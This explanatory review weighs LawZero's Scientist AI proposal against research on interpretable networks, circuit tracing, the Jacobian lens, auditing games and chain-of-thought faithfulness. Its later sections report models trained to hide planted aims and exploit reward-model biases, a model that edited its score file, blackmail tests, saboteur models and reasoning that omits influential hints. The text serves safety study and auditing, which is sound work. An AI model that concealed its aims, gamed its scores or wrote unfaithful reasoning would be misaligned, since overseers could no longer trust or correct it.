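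In another experiment, networks had to predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no facts were true. One network had named variables for only two of the facts. The true values of two facts allow a score of at most 0.875 on the ranking measure from the protein experiments, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The network scored 0.999 because it had encoded information about the third fact in the two named variables. In these networks, leakage also made one of the named facts appear more important to the answer than it was, so an auditor who ranked the concepts by their influence would have been misled.

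Even without leakage into the answer, a network may not predict a concept from the part of the image that the concept names. Margeloiu and colleagues used methods that highlight the parts of an image a network responds to. For "leg colour", the highlights missed the bird's legs. They caution that the highlighting methods may be at fault. But the training data gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could have recognised the species first and inferred the leg colour from it. The attributes would then be accurate without being the basis for the identification.

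### Attempts to stop leakage

One remedy is to add unnamed variables, meant to hold any information the named concepts leave out. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one to the three-fact network, it did not reliably pick up the missing fact, and it sometimes carried information about the named facts. Another remedy, concept whitening, trains the network so that its concepts are uncorrelated. In a test with handwritten digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could still work out each concept from the variables assigned to the others, because uncorrelated variables can still share information.

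Havasi and colleagues compared "hard" networks, whose answering part receives only a yes or no for each concept, with networks that pass on probabilities. A hard network sets each concept to yes or no at random, according to its estimated probability, and answers from those values. It repeats this many times and averages the answers. The answering part is trained on the true concept values, so it never learns to use extra information encoded in the decimals of the probabilities. In the example, it could only guess between cat and dog.

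Hard networks are usually less accurate. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to missing concepts and to predicting each concept separately, which can lead a network to predict that an animal has both fur and scales. They added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables and had the network predict the named concepts in sequence, using its earlier predictions to make later ones. They report that the resulting network was competitive with leaky networks in accuracy, and that its concepts and its answers after corrections were much more accurate. The unnamed variables may be impossible to interpret. A user who needs an answer based only on named concepts can exclude them, but this reduces accuracy somewhat.

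They also proposed a score for how much the named concepts leave out:

C = I(answer; concepts) / I(answer; concepts and input),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another, in bits. In the three-fact example, the answer is worth one bit. Two of the facts settle it half the time and otherwise leave it completely open, so they supply half a bit, and C is about 0.5. This is one of the few direct measures of the completeness that an audit needs. But it is an average over many cases, and an unnamed influence on one answer in 10,000 would hardly change it.

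Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that yes-or-no values fully solve the problem. They found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than one might expect. Twenty such values, carrying at most one bit each, can distinguish about a million cases.

Scientist AI would also draw each latent statement as true or false before using it, so decimals could not encode extra information. But the statements would not be a bottleneck. In the blog post example, the Predictor would receive the post as well as the value drawn for the author's motive, so something else in the text, such as its writing style, could affect the answer without appearing in the trace. Koh and colleagues point out that such a direct path makes corrections harder to interpret, because the network may still be estimating the concept from the raw input. An auditor who tells Scientist AI that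 the author has no motive could face the same difficulty.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts as leakage any accuracy above the best that the true concepts would allow. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the answer, and checks whether the learned values predict more than the true ones. In its example, a model's value for the concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model identify men. This kind of leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it can easily go unnoticed.

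A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more each predicted concept revealed about the answer than its true value did, in one training run for each of four designs. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts were useless for explaining the answer.

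All these measures require true concept values. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested theirs mainly on synthetic data, where they controlled the leakage. The measures could not be applied to the motives of thousands of authors, because nobody could supply the true values.

LawZero's argument that private meanings would be disadvantageous is somewhat persuasive here, because each of these networks learned only one narrow task. Training on many subjects may well reduce codes that look deliberate, like the one for cats and dogs. The argument is weaker against the result with fours and fives, where the information leaked even though nothing in training encouraged it.

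### Language models with named concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, added a layer of named concepts to existing language models. To sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each category and got between 208 and 476 per dataset. A program then scored how closely each text matched each concept, and the network learned to reproduce those scores. A final step used a weighted sum of the network's concept scores to choose the category.

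On four datasets, the concept network's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary network's. Without a filter that the researchers applied to the training scores, it was one to five points lower. The filter set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a category other than the text's correct one. Suppose ChatGPT had proposed "praises the acting" for positive reviews. A negative review that praised the acting but hated the plot would then get a zero for that concept. The network would learn to detect something closer to "praises the acting and liked the film", which already contains the answer. Sun and colleagues say the filter corrects inaccurate scores, and it probably does remove some errors, but it also leaks the correct category into the training scores.

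They also built a version that generates text and report that it matched ordinary models. *Concept Layers* (2025) notes that these models depend on an outside language model to choose the concepts, handle one task at a time, and have a bottleneck only at the last layer. An auditor can see how the concepts add up to an answer, but not how the network arrived at the concepts.

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from the developer Guide Labs, appears to be the largest language model of this kind in 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. An automated system first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text using a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts. The model learned to predict these labels along with the text. The score it gives each possible word is an exact sum of contributions, some from named concepts and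 the rest from parts without names. In an invented example, a score of 4.0 for the word "toxic" consists of 2.5 from "chemical hazards", 0.5 from "accusations" and 1.0 from unnamed parts. A user can turn a concept up or down and see how the text changes.

According to the developer's own figures, making the model readable did little harm to its performance. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's weights. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that it reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through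 them.

These results weaken the common assumption that a readable model must perform poorly. They are less useful for the kind of audit LawZero has in mind, because the concepts are labels for passages of text, whereas statements in an explanation trace are supposed to be true or false. A large contribution from "chemical hazards" shows that the model associated the passage with that subject, not that it represented a compound in the passage as dangerous. Some of each prediction also still comes from unnamed parts of the network, which an auditor looking for a hidden aim would have to examine.

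### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to simplify the network first and name its parts afterwards. In an ordinary neural network, each neuron (a small unit that combines numbers) connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with nearly all the weights set to zero, which removes the connections those weights represent. After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

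The models learned to continue Python code. The researchers picked 20 simple tasks in which a model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its answers accurate, and called the remaining part the circuit for that task. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

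The simplest circuit decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which gives the matching closing mark.

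Gao and colleagues tested this account by holding everything outside the circuit at its average values, and performance on the task stayed intact. When they instead removed the circuit and kept everything else, performance dropped severely. Their account was therefore legible and close to complete for this one task, although they caution that this kind of test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

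The researchers then used a circuit to find mistakes. One model detects whether a list contains another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average and that a very long list would dilute it. Both changes made the model give wrong answers, and diluting the average also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers predicted these errors from the account of the model's reasoning before they saw them, which is what an audit should be able to do.

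Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They chose three circuits that seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work to understand. At that rate, 10,000 equally simple behaviours would take one person more than 40 years.

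*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, which suggests a way to divide the work into smaller pieces. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at every layer. Changing the quotation-mark variable in the sparse model changed the ordinary model's output in the expected direction. They propose using this method for narrow but important subjects such as deception. LawZero could in principle do the same with its inference network, which would avoid running a sparse network for every answer. However, the results so far come from two small tasks.

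### Explanations trained as latent variables

The experiment closest to Scientist AI's Explainer comes from a group that included Bengio. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as a latent variable. In one task, the question X is a sentence from a film review, such as "A deeply moving storyline", and the answer Y is whether it is subjective or objective. The explanation Z might be "This review expresses personal feelings". The aim is to sample explanations in proportion to

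P(Z | X, Y) ∝ P(Z | X) × P(Y | X, Z).

The first factor is larger for explanations to which a language model assigns a high probability after the review, and the second is larger for those that make the correct answer likely. Suppose the explanation about feelings has a probability of 0.02 and gives "subjective" a probability of 0.9, while "This review describes the plot" has a probability of 0.03 and gives "subjective" 0.2. The products are 0.018 and 0.006, so a good sampler should produce the explanation about feelings three times as often as the one about the plot.

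Hu and colleagues used a GFlowNet to train a language model with 6 billion weights to write explanations for reviews. For each new review, the trained model wrote ten explanations, the original model gave an answer after each one, and a majority vote decided the final answer. With 10 labelled examples, this method was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.3% for ordinary training on the answers alone. With 20 examples, the figures were 81.1% and 69.1%, but with 50, ordinary training was slightly more accurate.

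The gains were larger in arithmetic, where the explanation was a series of steps using a calculator. The model solved 95.2% of problems with three numbers, compared with 72.1% after ordinary training. On problems with five numbers, longer than any in training, it solved 40.7%, compared with 12.8%. The researchers also tried standard reinforcement learning, which looks for the highest-scoring explanations instead of sampling them in proportion to their scores. This produced steps that scored well but made no sense, and many were not valid calculator instructions. The result supports LawZero's plan to sample explanations instead of maximising a score.

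The experiment is weaker evidence for readable reasoning. The score depends on how likely a language model is to write the explanation, not on whether the explanation is true. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't improve the model's knowledge or stop it from making false statements. The model also sees the review again when it answers, so it could ignore the explanation. The paper's main results are about accuracy and don't show whether reading the ten explanations would help someone spot a wrong answer.

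In Scientist AI, a Predictor trained on separate records of claims and facts is supposed to supply the missing judgement of truth. LawZero's *Research* page describes no experiment that trains a model on such records. The one experimental paper it lists tests whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal numbers. A small test of the Predictor idea should be feasible. Researchers could invent a few thousand facts, write documents in which some sources lie about them, and train one model on the plain documents and another on records of who said what. They could then ask both models which claims are true, and check whether the second model's stated reasons for distrusting a source match the planted lies.

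## How far the inside of a language model can be audited

Concept bottleneck networks and sparse networks have readable parts because researchers designed them that way. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers instead try to work out how an ordinary trained network computes its answers. If this worked well enough on language models, people would have less need for an explicit world model. LawZero may also need such methods, because its inference network would probably be no easier to read than a language model.

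### Superposition and sparse features

The obvious way to read a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. This rarely works on language models because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. In this invented example, two neurons represent three concepts:

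| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Toxicity | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A text about Texas alone produces the pattern (1, 0). A text about Texas and toxicity produces the sum of their rows, (0.5, 0.87). A later part of the network can recover the concepts by multiplying this pattern by each row and adding up the products, which gives 0.5 for Texas, 0.5 for toxicity and −1 for rhyme. It then ignores negative results. This method fails when all three concepts are present, because the rows add up to (0, 0), the same pattern as when none are. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once. An auditor who looked only at neuron 1 would see it react to all three concepts.

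A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the first network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce for a piece of text, and converts them into a much longer list of features. For any given text, nearly all the features are zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations from the list, and training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × penalty for active features,

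where λ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. In the example, a good autoencoder would have three features, and only the one for Texas would be active for a text about Texas.

The designers of a concept bottleneck name its concepts before training, whereas researchers label a language model's features afterwards, by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. Ameisen and colleagues warn that these labels are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

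### Tracing one answer

Knowing which features are active does not show how they lead to an answer. To trace this, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transformer processes text in a series of stages called layers, and the transcoder's features imitate what the neurons in each layer pass on to later layers. Researchers can then substitute the features for the neurons to get a replacement model with more readable parts.

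Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic, using 30 million features. When they gave the model the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers investigated this in four steps:

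1. They ran the model on the text and recorded which features were active, typically about a hundred per token.
2. Wherever the features failed to reproduce the neurons' output, they added a correction called an error node. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original for this text.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the answer.
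4. They removed the features and links with little influence, labelled the remaining features, and grouped those with similar meanings.

In the third step, one feature's contribution to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 to "say Austin" (invented figures), it contributes 0.6. These contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed, taking as given which earlier words it draws on at each point.

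The result is an attribution graph, with arrows from each feature to the features it influences. In this graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both increased the probability of "Austin". A direct arrow also linked "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model continued with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step helped produce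 the original answer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the texts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even they cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

The error nodes provide one measure of what is missing. With a set of 10 million features, Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61% of the influence on an answer back to the original text. The rest came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Without the corrections, their best replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as that model only half the time, in a test that excluded the easiest tokens.

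Making a graph small enough to read removes more of the explanation. For one text, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no important influence came from error nodes or from parts the researchers had removed. The score fell to 0.70 when they cut the graph to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at 27 nodes.

The method also does not explain why the model draws on one word rather than another. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked that option as correct, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year, which is the step an auditor would need to see to check the reasoning.

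In another test, someone asked for malware in a message with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably learned little about such unusual text. This seriously limits an auditor looking for hidden aims, because such an aim might affect the model's behaviour only in unusual situations.

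Features can also divide a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve texts that the model continued with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. An auditor who monitored only one feature for deception could similarly miss deception in other contexts.

*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) makes the method available for models with public weights, so outside researchers can look for further gaps. Lindsey and colleagues caution against treating the method as ready for safety audits. They write that it might catch some problems by luck, but that finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

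### Sparse features and simpler tools

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for the practical task of detecting requests with a harmful purpose, including those that used tricks to get past a model's refusals. They compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of a network's activations and uses the result to classify a request as harmful or not. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples.

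The researchers used 4,046 labelled requests for training. The hardest test used another 3,850 from different sources, with unfamiliar tricks. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless requests, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

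A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the original ones, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the information about harmful intent. An auditor who read only the features could not have recovered that information.

Other tests have given similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding sparse features to simpler methods did not consistently improve them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should find. The autoencoder recovered only 9% of them.

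Smith and colleagues moved their effort to other research but still expect sparse autoencoders to help researchers explore puzzling behaviour. The autoencoders' features had helped them notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as how often a request ended in a bracket. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find flaws in a dataset about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that a future form of autoencoder might be more useful than the current ones.

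The comparison with probes is also somewhat unfair to sparse features as an auditing tool, because a probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. An auditor searching for an aim that nobody has thought of has no such examples, but a list of active features might help her think of it. Experiments with planted aims could test whether this works in practice.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

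LawZero's explanation traces can contain only what someone can express as a statement. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) provides evidence on how much of a language model's internal computation has such a form. Its authors, at Anthropic, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ),

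where h(ℓ) stands for the activations at that layer and h(final) for those at the last layer, which determine the next word. The derivative measures how much a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. By averaging over 1,000 texts, the researchers found, for every token in the vocabulary, a pattern of activations that generally makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. Patterns of this kind make up what they call the J-space, and about 25 of them are meaningfully active at a time.

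One test used the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it, the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the text nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

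The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations but has a large effect on reasoning. The researchers split their measurement of each unspoken concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that with the J-space fully suppressed, the model remained fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

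This is encouraging for LawZero. If networks use concepts that can be expressed in statements when they reason in several steps, a trace made of such statements could in principle cover much of that reasoning.

Other computations bypassed the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so an auditor could not have told from the lens alone whether the model was using the word.

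In another task, the model had to continue a text whose lines were roughly equal in length. It broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model how long a line was. The lens could therefore detect the line length only when the task required the model to report it or reason with it.

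The Predictor's single-pass answers may depend heavily on computations of this automatic kind. If so, a bias could affect a probability even though the Explainer could not express that bias as a statement. The slower mode might reduce this risk, but a network would still produce each estimate in a single pass.

The lens also shows separate words instead of statements. If it showed "toxic" and "compound", an auditor would not know whether the network represented the compound as toxic, as harmless, or as something a blogger had called toxic. The researchers acknowledge that the lens misses concepts without a single-token name and that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the results come from Anthropic's tests on its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a public model.

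### How coherent the implicit world model is

An explicit world model could store "France" as a single entry and use it to answer every question about France. If a language model's implicit world model doesn't work this way, an auditor who corrects a fact in one place might leave the same error elsewhere.

Using the Jacobian lens, the researchers swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in the same way while asking about the country's capital, language and continent. The model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", so all three answers depended on the same representation.

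The result was less consistent with a wider range of concepts. The researchers tried 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. Only 76 swaps produced the right new answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Country swaps worked best and number-word swaps worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have had the wrong patterns for them, so the failures do not prove that the model's knowledge is fragmented. But an auditor could not assume that changing one representation would change every answer that depends on it.

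In their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel for almost every text they examined. For example, one mechanism links "Dallas" directly to "Austin" without going through the state. If an auditor corrected the model's belief about which state Dallas is in, the model might still answer "Austin" because of that direct link.

A model can also produce a correct answer without representing what it means. In one test, Lindsey and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words and asked the model to put the letters together. The model wrote the word correctly, but the graph showed that separate mechanisms had supplied the letters and that the model never combined their results internally. No feature for a bomb helped to produce the word, so the model began to comply with a request that it refused when the word appeared openly.

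Accurate answers are therefore weak evidence that a network contains a coherent model. Scientist AI's inference network, too, could learn shortcuts that match the theories on common questions but not on rare ones. LawZero's training penalty for inconsistent probabilities is meant to discourage this. Nobody has tested whether it would remove the shortcuts or only make their outputs consistent on the questions covered in training.

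### Games with planted aims

Researchers have planted flaws in language models to see whether auditors would find them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls such experiments auditing games. Nobody can yet run one on a Scientist AI.

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. As Lindsey and colleagues recount, Marks's team first trained a language model on invented documents about a study that had found biases in reward models, which are networks that rate a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of the biases. It then began to exploit others that it had only read about, for example by ending a poem with an extra verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised any mention of the biases, so the model did not reveal its aim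 when asked.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors found a model's hidden aim. This shows that people can uncover an aim that a model's answers don't reveal. But with only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with attribution graphs. A feature for the reward model biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers had found a clear trace of the aim inside the model, but they already knew what the aim was. They also found that the model's habit of recommending chocolate depended mostly on other pathways, so an auditor who removed the bias features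 could have left much of it in place.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, because human experts are scarce and cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or flattery of the user, in copies of a language model with 70 billion weights. They planted each behaviour in two ways and combined each with two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. Another language model judged whether any of the guesses was right.

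The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the conversation format, and did not look inside the target. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average.

Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. On that model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government.

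The advantage disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Readable evidence did not always lead the agent to the planted behaviour. One such behaviour was writing programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming tests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent, or a person, might have made the connection. But a real auditor has no judge to tell her which of her ten guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training.

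Auditors have done better with models that do not try to hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit models before release. A person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to conceal their behaviour, so the test does not show whether these methods would catch a model that had.

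The Jacobian lens has also uncovered behaviour in more realistic settings. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In a test that tempted Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail someone, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model did not attempt blackmail, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed such words in the J-space. Someone who had read only the model's answers would have judged it too favourably.

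### What would carry over to Scientist AI

Judged by the four tests of an audit, the methods have different strengths, but none gives a complete account:

| Method | Legible | Faithful | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | Partly, through labels that people add later | Only if someone tests them by changing them | No, they discard information | Partly, but the output is long and noisy |
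| Attribution graphs | Yes, for about a quarter of texts | Often, when tests on the original model confirm them | No, they omit attention and contain error nodes | Only for a few answers |
| Jacobian lens | Partly, as single words | In some tasks, as swaps show | No, it covers at most a tenth of the variation in activations | Yes |
| Linear probes | Yes, for the one question each probe asks | No, the network may not use what a probe finds | No | Yes, if labelled examples exist |

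If the inference network had a language model's architecture, researchers could train sparse autoencoders and transcoders on it much as they do on language models. An attribution graph explains one token, so a language model's reply of several hundred words would need several hundred graphs, but a single graph might cover the Predictor's single-pass answer, which is one probability. The Predictor would also give the same answer whenever it was asked the same question, making it easier to test the effect of changing a feature.

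The Jacobian lens relies on the words a model might write, so it would need adapting for the Predictor, which outputs only a probability. If the Predictor retained enough information to predict text, as LawZero expects, researchers might be able to add an output layer for words and apply the lens to that. They could also use the lens on the Explainer, which generates text.

An explanation trace would give auditors a list of premises to check with these tools. In the blog post example, suppose the trace listed only "the author had read the safety study", but features related to competitors were strongly active and suppressing them changed the toxicity estimate. The auditor would have found an influence that the trace left out. A language model's single-pass answer has no comparable list of premises, so it is harder to say what is missing.

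Linear probes could help elicit latent knowledge. Researchers could train a probe on compounds whose toxicity laboratories have measured, then compare its readings with the Predictor's answers about other compounds. If the probe indicated "toxic" while the Predictor reported a low probability of toxicity, the network might contain information that its answer did not reflect, although the probe could also be wrong. This would be much harder to do for an author's motives, because few examples would have reliable labels.

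## How far a language model's written reasoning can be trusted

Interpretability tools produce labels and numbers that an auditor has to interpret. A chain of thought is easier to use because the model writes it in ordinary words before it answers. It is the closest thing in use to Scientist AI's explanation trace, and researchers have tested it extensively. It often omits something that changed the answer, but monitors can detect more misbehaviour with it than without it.

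### Planting a hint

A common way to test a chain of thought is to plant a hint. In this invented example, the test has three steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice chemistry question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

If the text gives only chemical reasons for C, it omits the influence that changed the answer, and researchers call it unfaithful. By the four tests of an audit, it is at least incomplete, and the chemical reasons may or may not have contributed to the answer. This experiment covers only influences that researchers think to plant.

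Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They added biases to their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the chains of thought by cutting them short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing them. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the step probably did little to produce it. The answers depended heavily on the chain of thought in some tasks and much less in others.

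Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers could not take length as evidence that an explanation was complete.

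Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. The hints changed about 29% of the answers. When a hint changed an answer, the models mentioned it at rates between 39.7% and 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 53.9% for a user's suggestion and 35.5% for the kind mentioned least.

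The highest of these rates are far above those from 2025, but the comparison is rough because deciding what counts as mentioning a hint takes judgment. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates may also be a poor guide to how often models mention other influences. In a logic-puzzle study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

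Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of cases, only the chain of thought mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither the chain of thought nor the answer did. Young interprets a similar gap as models suppressing what they recognise internally. A simpler explanation is that training favours short answers that leave out how the model reached them.

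Outsiders often cannot read a model's full chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models gave users only a summary as of May 2026. Anthropic's models could return the full text or a summary, but some of the newest returned neither by default. Specialist evaluators can lack access too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it could not see the chains of thought of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

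### Incomplete text can still be useful

A monitor, which is a person or, more often, another AI that looks for misbehaviour, does not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. If the model writes in its chain of thought that it will change the test instead of fixing the program, a monitor can catch the cheating even if the text omits other parts of the reasoning. OpenAI researchers and others argued in a mid-2025 paper, reported by Gizmodo, that chain of thought was valuable for monitoring AI agents but "fragile".

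OpenAI measures this value with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. A model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced it or whether it cheated. The score multiplies the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, so a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Longer chains of thought generally led to higher scores.

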